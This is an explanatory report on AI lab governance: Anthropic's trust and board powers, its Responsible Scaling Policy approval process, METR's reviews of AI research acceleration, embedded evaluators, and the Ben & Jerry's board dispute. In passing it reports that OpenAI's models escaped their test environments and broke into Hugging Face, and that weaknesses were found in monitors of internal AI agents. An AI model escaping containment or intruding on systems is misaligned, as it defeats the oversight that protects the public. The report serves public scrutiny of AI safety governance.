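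The old override percentages cannot have survived in their original form, because they counted preferred stock, which is not among the five classes. The founders now have the decisive vote on general matters. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast their votes. If there is no majority, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's, which is the only situation where outside investors could decide a contested vote. The founders' control ends when fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

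Mowshowitz reads the new rules to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The designated seat on the board is one way this could happen. The founders' votes elect three directors, the trust can choose another three without interference, and the designated director is the seventh. If the founders and the trust were in dispute, the seventh director would have the deciding vote, and the employees could end up choosing that director.

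The employees vote only if the board's nominating committee has first refused the trust's decision. Anthropic put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Stock exchange rules usually call for independent directors to handle nominations, but Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most of the board. The trust's power thus allowed a manager it oversees to join the committee that can refuse its decisions. To refuse one, she would still need the support of enough other members, who may include the trust's directors.

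Employees would not necessarily vote with the founders, though Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described their stock as a tie-breaker. They know more about the models than outside investors do, and OpenAI's staff included some of the researchers most worried about safety. But employees report to the managers and probably own shares whose value depends on launches, and they lose their votes if they join a competitor. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their way, whereas Anthropic's rules would let its employees do something similar by voting.

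The trustees can still appoint three directors without anyone's approval, and their power has no end date. Although the designated seat does not let the founders and employees abolish the trust, they can use it to deny the trust a reliable majority, which may be enough to get one model released.

### Is the trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* expressed an early suspicion that AI Lab Watch later took up. Stockholders could amend the trust by a vote, but the size of the vote required was then secret. The trust agreement also let the company and some large stockholders "enforce" the trust. If that meant they could force the trustees to do as investors wished, the trustees would have very little independence.

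The worry about enforcement now looks weaker. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue trustees for ignoring their duties, so Delaware law allows its founders to name someone who can. An independent adviser told AI Lab Watch that the clause was normal and only mattered if the trust broke its own rules. But a large investor could sue trustees for neglecting stockholders' returns, while members of the public could not sue them for allowing the release of a dangerous model.

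Outside investors are also less of a threat to the trust than they were in 2023. Under the new structure, they cannot win an ordinary vote against the founders, and Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting stock. Anthropic told prospective buyers that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Critics had feared that investors would abolish the trust when it became inconvenient, but investors cannot do so as long as the founders keep control and want the trust.

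But the founders include the chief executive and the president, whose incentives the trust was meant to change. The founders have now gained more power over the other directors and, with the employees, some power over the trust's own choices. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1* that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but outsiders have to take it on faith, which the trustees were meant to make unnecessary.

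The trust's designers expected the board to make the important decisions and the trustees to influence them through appointments and advice. They never presented the trust as an emergency brake, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it was not ready to hold it up as an example for other companies. As a way to influence the board, the trust has done a reasonable amount. It has chosen at least four directors, including the lead independent director, Hastings, and the two members of the safety and risk committee. If the failsafe made investors willing to accept such a body, it may have been worth its drawbacks. The record of older independent boards can test that argument.

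Commercial pressure may be a harder test of the power to delay a release than any of the legal terms. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advised investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, and its suppliers are also its lenders and investors. Rijo found that Google could make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets and that Broadcom had agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash as rent for chips. A long delay could reduce sales and make some of this money harder to get.

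The share sale reduced the immediate danger. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. Google used $10 billion of its remaining $20 billion in conditional financing to buy shares, leaving $10 billion. A company with that much cash can afford to hold back a model for a few weeks. Anthropic is also less exposed to any one partner than OpenAI was to Microsoft in 2023 because it depends on several competing suppliers, though any of them would presumably be glad to hire its researchers.

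The trust will probably matter more after the founders leave. Once their special share ends, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so stockholders will need several elections to replace the directors they elect. No other stockholder will have a guaranteed majority of the general vote, and the trust will still elect most of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. Nobody knows when that will be, and the models that worry people most may be released long before then.

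## Who approves an Anthropic model, and what outside reviewers see

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide together whether to approve a model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors, but neither the trustees nor the directors usually approve models. The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. Version 3.4, the ninth since 2023, took effect on 8 July 2026.

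### From draft to decision

Most of the procedure concerns Anthropic's Risk Reports. Each report covers every model in public use and any internal model that Anthropic thinks could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, either by misbehaving or by speeding up AI research. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it.

A report goes through four steps:

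1. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer review the report and the comments. They make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or deploy models.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the trust.

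Anthropic's outside trustees therefore have a right to notice but no power to delay a release. The notice is fairly good, because they receive the staff's criticisms along with the managers' conclusions, but the managers do not have to wait for a reply.

Anthropic can release a model between Risk Reports, but if the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, the company must publish an analysis of it at that point. The rule about informing the board and the trust applies only to Risk Reports.

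Employees provide another check. Anthropic must show the complete report to at least 200 of them and a minimally redacted version to all staff with ordinary clearance, who were entitled to the complete report before July. Anyone who suspects a breach of the policy can report it anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's chain of command. The board gets a quarterly update on these breach reports and hears promptly about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. A director can receive complaints about the officer's conduct.

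### When the board and the trust must approve

The managers' authority has one exception. If marginal risk analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, so the trustees could refuse without the directors' support. This is the closest the policy comes to giving the trustees a power to delay.

The exception matters because managers need marginal risk analysis most when they cannot show that a model is safe. Suppose Anthropic's staff found that a new model could help a small team make a biological weapon, and that people could get around its safeguards with some effort. If a rival already sold an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Amodei might reasonably argue that Anthropic's release would change little. Under the policy, he could not act on that argument until the trustees, who own no Anthropic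 stock, accepted it. The report would also have to compare competitors' models and safeguards, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe Anthropic's efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The policy does not specify who judges whether the exception applies. In practice it is probably the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and Amodei, who approves the reasoning in the report. They could avoid a vote in good faith by concluding, for example, that the absolute risk is low, so no comparison with rivals is necessary. They could also decide that the comparison played a part but not a major one, in which case Anthropic must still publish the extra analysis but nobody outside management has to approve it.

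Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other systems unavoidably pose. This leaves another gap, because managers who want to continue may argue instead that it is good for Anthropic to be ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That reasoning depends on competitors just as much as a marginal risk analysis does, but a strict reader could call it an argument about benefits and conclude that no vote is required.

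Trustees receive the report and the staff's comments, so they could object if they disagreed. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review might catch a missing vote, though possibly many months late.

The effect of a refusal is also unclear. Presumably the company could not go ahead with whatever the report was meant to justify. But Risk Reports mostly cover models that people already use, and the policy has no rule for withdrawing a model. No vote under the exception is publicly known.

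### Deadlines

| What happens | Deadline | Could the model already be in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report | Every three to six months | Yes, by customers |
| The report's coverage date, after which it need not include new models | Up to 30 days before publication | Yes; a later model can wait for the next report |
| Anthropic analyses a significantly more capable model | On public release | Yes, by staff |
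| Anthropic analyses an internal model with significantly greater risks from misbehaviour or automated research | Within 30 days of determining that it has one | Yes, by staff |
| Managers inform the board and the trust of an approved report | "Promptly" | Yes |
| Outside reviewers receive the report, when there is a formal review | Within a week of the board and the trust | Yes |
| Outside reviewers comment | Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days of receipt | Yes |

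Any of these steps can come after somebody has started using the model. The 30 days for a risky internal model start when Anthropic decides that the risks are significantly greater, not when employees begin using it. If staff took a month to notice the increased risk, the public might wait two months. After a sudden jump in capability, the total wait depends on when in the cycle the jump happens.

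Outside reviewers normally receive a report after the trustees do, so the trustees might not have an independent opinion in the exceptional case where they must vote. Anthropic has said it will try to move towards finishing the outside review first, and may require this later. This would be worthwhile even if it took a few more weeks, because the trustees' judgement of technical evidence directly affects the outcome only when they vote under the exception.

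Published reviews have so far appeared well after the models they covered. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6, which it had already released, might sabotage its users' or developers' work. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, lists its review of that report on its updates page under 12 March. METR's review of the separate February Risk Report followed on 8 May, and its reviews of two parts of the August report on 20 October and 5 November.

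Anthropic does a separate internal check before employees use a model. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on this review. The report lists the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" as one limitation of its analysis. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* doesn't give the board or the trust a vote at this stage.

### The powers the trust gained in April 2026

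On 29 April 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.2 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the reviewers it selects. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses.

These powers help because none of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety. A trustee who finds a report unconvincing can now have specialists review all or part of it, in public or in private. A private review might be more useful, since the reviewers could discuss confidential details freely. Managers cannot choose a friendly reviewer unless the trustees agree. The policy also requires reviewers to have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and it excludes people with family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there.

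The briefings may matter most because they cover training, so Trustees can hear about a model months before its release and ask for a review when the first worrying results appear. However, the policy sets no frequency for the briefings, and a request for a review does not pause anything while the reviewers work.

The trust has these powers only as long as the policy grants them. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The trustees could object to losing their right to request reviews but could not veto the change, so to stop it they would need votes from the directors they had elected.

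### From a promise to pause to a duty to explain

Earlier versions of the policy would have given an outside member a much firmer rule to cite. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

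Version 3.0 dropped this on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates the steps it expects to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. It explained the change as a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

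PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* criticized the company for replacing its original commitment with softer language about "responsible development" and "risk management." The original text had required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. To such critics, the promise mattered because it would bind Anthropic even when keeping it was expensive.

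Anthropic's argument is strong against a long pause by one company, since a year's delay would probably give someone else the lead, but it is weaker against a pause of a few weeks to finish a safeguard. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the old rule as the default and let the trustees waive it once rivals were racing ahead. In its defence, the company had found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, and it could already change the old promise by amending the policy.

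The change makes it harder for outside members to object. Under the old policy, a trustee could have asked whether a specific safeguard existed. Now the trustee has to judge whether a long argument is good enough, and Amodei makes the final decision unless the exception applies.

In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is. The policy therefore doesn't stop managers from agreeing to a delay the trustees ask for.

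### The August report and METR's assessment

In autumn 2026, outsiders had an unusually good chance to compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it knew about whether AI had sped up its research enough to cross one of the policy's thresholds. Anthropic worries about such a speedup because it could bring on all the other dangers before anyone was ready.

The threshold can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects the pace of AI progress to double, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain. Doubling means making two ordinary years of progress in one. If an ordinary year tripled both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, the effective scale of training would grow ninefold, and a doubled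 pace would mean roughly 81-fold growth. Doubling each researcher's productivity does not count by itself, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

Anthropic revised this definition on 8 July 2026 to clarify that the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere, leaving overall progress constant.

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had sped up progress considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less definite in private. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a true figure above two "plausible". METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would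 have told readers more than "less than two".

The public statement is hard to call false because it was close to Anthropic's best guess, though it left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.

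This was METR's second complaint about this part of a Risk Report. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. That report had relied on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and question wording, and noted that people generally find such effects hard to estimate. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

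The policy entitles the trustees to the fuller August report, so they should have received it soon after managers approved it. If so, they could have asked in August why the public version sounded more certain, or requested a review of that section. Neither the trust nor Anthropic has said whether they did.

#### How METR measured the acceleration

On the same day, METR published its own, broader study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study's methods. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

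METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with clear goals about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was a combined index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The 95% confidence interval for the index ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. On this evidence, Anthropic was near the threshold but could not be confidently placed above or below it.

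Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew a much more alarming conclusion. He emphasised that METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without much human help, less than a year away, but allowed that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) focused on the awkward timing, since Amodei had been calling for the industry to slow down.

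#### What Anthropic removed

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

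Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a description of how AI speeds up research would be valuable to any rival. But the same reason will apply every time, and most strongly to the best evidence. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, which is still much better than trusting only Anthropic's. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

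### What meeting the threshold triggered

Anthropic changed its position within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the documents for the company's share sale. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research.

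Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The company, the board or the trust can each decide that the cuts are that serious. But a model is highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. The November decision rested on expectations about future models, so Anthropic could argue that the requirement did not yet apply. That argument would make little practical difference while METR was reviewing the reports anyway.

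The policy also lists measures that Anthropic plans to take at this threshold:

- ambitious research projects to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers;
- complete logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble;
- systematic tests of how its models behave;
- an internal team that finds ways around the safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
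- Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one disinterested outside reviewer.

Anthropic had begun some of this work before November, and it describes the underlying safety goals as public targets rather than "hard commitments". It recommends much more for the industry, including security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, and controls strict enough to restrain even a company's chief executive.

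Two commitments in an appendix require delay, but only under certain conditions. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then take precautions at least as strong as theirs before it proceeds.

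Neither condition fitted November 2026 very well. OpenAI launched a new flagship model that month, so it is difficult to claim clear evidence of a lasting lead. And after OpenAI's models had twice escaped their test environments that summer, few people would have called every competitor's safety case strong. The commitments apply to a company that is far ahead or whose rivals are all careful, but not to one in a close race with rivals that make mistakes.

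In such a race, Anthropic's main reason for continuing is likely to be that others will continue too. In that case, the exception for marginal risk analysis should require the board and the trust to vote. The next Risk Report is due between November 2026 and February 2027. If Anthropic concludes in it that the absolute risk is high, the trustees should get their first vote. If it concludes that the risk is still low, as METR agreed it was in July, managers can approve the report themselves.

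#### The delay announced on 30 November

Twenty days after declaring the threshold met, Anthropic announced a delay that its published policy did not obviously require. News reports differed on what was being delayed. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amodei had postponed pre-training of the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also described a delay in training, but Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

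TechCrunch's version is the most specific, and later training would delay the eventual release anyway. Anthropic may also have done both.

Amodei could order the delay himself, and he would wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Under the policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer can decide whether they are satisfied, much as OpenAI's managers decided when to end their pauses. The trustees could ask about it at their next briefing.

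The delay also makes Anthropic's case for dropping its old promise somewhat less convincing. In February the company argued that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, yet nine months later it paused alone for at least six weeks. It evidently considered a short pause acceptable, at least when it had just raised a great deal of money.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk directly to staff. Accenture will also test models and their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that there were not yet any standards for what such evaluators should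 see or how they should report it, or a settled way of paying for them.

Anthropic added METR in October. Syzov reported in Ukrainian that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and talking to several others, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had broken into.

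METR's terms varied between its recent projects, which affects how much readers can rely on each.

| METR's work | What its staff could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, 20 October | The internal Risk Report only | Could veto the review or cut any part; cut nothing |
| Assessment of acceleration, 5 November | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact any non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |
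| Embedded access, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | No veto; can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance |

The categories for embedded evaluators include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic designs its models. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a cut was justified. METR seems to have done the November assessment under broader terms, perhaps because it began the work in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) noted in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR had agreed to that review before the October announcement and expected different terms in future.

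#### Can they hold anything up?

Anthropic has published nothing that gives embedded evaluators authority to stop training, internal deployment or a release. Amodei described their job as checking that the company follows its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic also stressed that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

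In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR could not fill that role because it was too small, some of its staff had close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also rejected the comparison with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, because those examiners act for a government.

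SE Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced METR's terms, and some of the criticism is now weaker. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments, so it can probably hire. Its November findings embarrassed Anthropic during a share sale, which is fair evidence that friendships had not made METR timid. The point about authority still holds, because METR's findings can lead only to a publication, while a bank examiner's can lead to an order from the regulator.

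Publication does have some effect. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold five days after METR's reports appeared. Its own researchers may have reached the same view independently, but it would have been uncomfortable for the company to keep denying it. Access can also reveal faults the company would want to fix. In March 2026, before the embedded arrangement, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

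Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, so a harsh finding by Accenture could damage a large commercial relationship. METR is a more credible critic because it refuses payment, but Accenture may be better at testing how businesses use the models.

Embedded evaluators could delay a release if they worked through people who have formal power. The policy does not yet give them a way to report to the trustees, who see Risk Reports and get briefings from the company. An evaluator who saw a dangerous result in training could publish it, subject to agreed redactions, but might reasonably hesitate to alarm the public over something unconfirmed. A private line to the trustees would avoid this problem. It would also give the trustees a source of information independent of the chief executive, which OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. Anthropic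 could set it up without amending its charter.

Amodei wants Congress to go further. In his November essay he proposed a law that would require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, outside audits, limits on the speed of AI progress and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A company could then no longer end evaluators' access at its own discretion. Whether the evaluators could also delay a model would depend on what the regulator could do with their reports.

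## Ben and Jerry's independent board

Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the Vermont ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and gave the brand's independent directors authority over its social mission. In 2021 the directors tried to end sales in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. They fought their company for more than four years, and the dispute was still in court in autumn 2026. No member of OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust has publicly fought their company for months over a profitable product.

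*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, treats this case as the precedent for OpenAI and Anthropic. It uses "guardians" to mean people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes. The paper also relies on Unilever's court briefs for parts of the story, so its account of the directors' motives calls for some caution.

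### What Unilever accepted in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and became known for their ice cream and progressive politics. By 1999 the company's shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and buyers were interested. Unilever bought the company and became its only stockholder. It kept control of finance and operations and chose the chief executive.

The new board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, and the nine independent directors chose their own successors. Only a majority of the independents could ask for one of them to be removed. The independents had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and oversaw the company's charitable giving. They could also stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that a majority of the board reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity.

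Where to sell ice cream is a question about both a brand's values and its sales. Like Ben and Jerry's board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a veto within one subject, and it may face similar arguments about where that subject ends.

For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In 2008, according to the board, Unilever's chief executive at Ben & Jerry's proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. Relations were often tense, and the directors sometimes considered suing.

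### The 2021 decision and its reversal

Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold the ice cream in the West Bank. Activists began pressing the board to end those sales around 2014. Anuradha Mittal, who ran the non-profit Oakland Institute, became the board's chair in 2018. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan a withdrawal from Israeli settlements. Zinger kept selling there and apparently had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location.

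On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's agreement when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not agreed to that promise and told NBC that the announcement did not reflect their position.

Unilever faced most of the reaction. At least six US states used laws against boycotts of Israel to order their pension funds to sell its securities. Zinger sued, as did some investors, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

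In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring to him all the rights he needed to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against, but Unilever replied that the deal "has already closed" (Fortune, 2022). The directors could object to a licence, so Unilever sold the business instead and completed the sale before a court could intervene. Managers who released an AI model over a committee's objection could likewise act before a court intervened.

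### The lawsuits and the new board

The two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose with its consent, and later $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had withheld payments and blocked four attempts to speak publicly about Israel and Gaza. Unilever denied the claims. An arbitrator had already found that Unilever acted reasonably in rejecting Mittal's first choice of recipients.

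In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Fried and Reiter call this a divorce that permanently protects Unilever from the directors, but Reuters reported in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026) that Unilever had kept 19.9% of Magnum.

As the companies separated, Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit for independent directors and applied it retroactively, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining three independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only two board members, both linked to the parent company.

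On 21 August 2026 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), Castel found that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments.

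Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation, whose funding Unilever had cut off in 2025 after a dispute over an audit. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The new directors have backgrounds in areas such as civil rights and environmental justice, so Magnum has not simply appointed industry executives (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*).

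Magnum then filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of abusive behaviour and of steering about $350,000 from the foundation to her own non-profit (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Her lawyers call this intimidation, and she is suing for defamation. In late October the founders were trying to separate the brand from Magnum (Neerman, *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*, 2026).

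### How guardians can defeat their own mission

Fried and Reiter worry that guardians may do too much, whereas critics of such arrangements usually expect them to do too little, because a company needs money and its investors, partners and employees with shares all prefer profit. A company can tie pay to profit, but it has no comparable way to reward someone for benefiting humanity. If investors also cannot dismiss the guardians, the guardians can impose large costs without bearing any themselves. The owner will look for a way round them, and once it finds one, the mission may be worse off than if the guardians had done nothing. Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" and regard OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 as the second example.

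The Ben & Jerry's case strongly supports the claim that a company can find ways around an independent board. Unilever sold the Israeli rights and then spun off the whole business, and Magnum rewrote the rules on who could serve on the board. The rule change shows that even if nobody can dismiss an outside body's members, someone may be able to change the conditions for membership.

It is less clear that the mission ended worse off. On Israel it did, by the directors' own standard, because Zinger once needed a licence that they could refuse to renew and now needs no permission. But Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott lay outside the company's historical mission, which concerned causes such as sustainable farming, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk. If they are right, the failure in Israel is weak evidence of how well the directors protected the mission they were given.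 They may have protected it well in Waterbury. Better evidence of damage to the original mission came later, when the foundation lost its funding and the independent directors lost their seats.

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, blames the structure for a different reason, which is that it exposes a subsidiary with a social purpose to an unchecked parent with other motives. It argues that the parent should owe the subsidiary duties like those of a fiduciary. Castel's ruling gives this view some support, since the directors had considerable powers on paper but could not sue on the company's behalf to defend them. OpenAI's committee is better placed, because two attorneys general can enforce the company's commitments.

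### What the dispute cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a very short period around the announcement, though they acknowledge that it had also published disappointing results. The article they cite is dated 22 July 2021, three days after the announcement, and its headline links a 6% fall in the shares to rising commodity prices and a weaker outlook for profit margins. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so a 6% fall comes to about $9 billion, nearly the whole loss.

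Gioino gave larger figures that do not appear in the paper, including a fall of 8% in the first week and a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. If the results explain about six of the eight points, everything else that happened that week accounts for only two points, or roughly $3 billion. Gioino also reported that the shares were down by more than a fifth after six months. That was in January 2022, when news broke of Unilever's failed bid for the consumer health business of the drug maker GSK.

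The chief executive's departure is weak evidence too. Alan Jope announced in September 2022 that he would retire, and Fried and Reiter cite a headline that mentions the "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor, Nelson Peltz. Peltz had urged Jope to end the boycott, so the dispute may have played a part, but Peltz's fund bought into companies it thought were performing badly in general.

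The costs that clearly came from the dispute are much smaller than $10 billion. By Gioino's count, state pension funds sold almost $1 billion of holdings, less than 1% of Unilever's value. The 2022 settlement committed the company to at least $25 million, and it also paid for several years of litigation. The dispute may have reduced Unilever's market value by a few billion dollars, or much less. That was still a high cost for a dispute over ice cream sales in one small market, so Fried and Reiter's argument still holds, but $10 billion is not a good estimate of what guardians cost.

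### Have only three companies tried this?

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have guardians who can override investors and missions understood from the start to be "sharply at odds" with investors' interests. Gioino's article left out the condition about missions. Without that condition, the claim is wrong, because foundations and trusts control several large companies.

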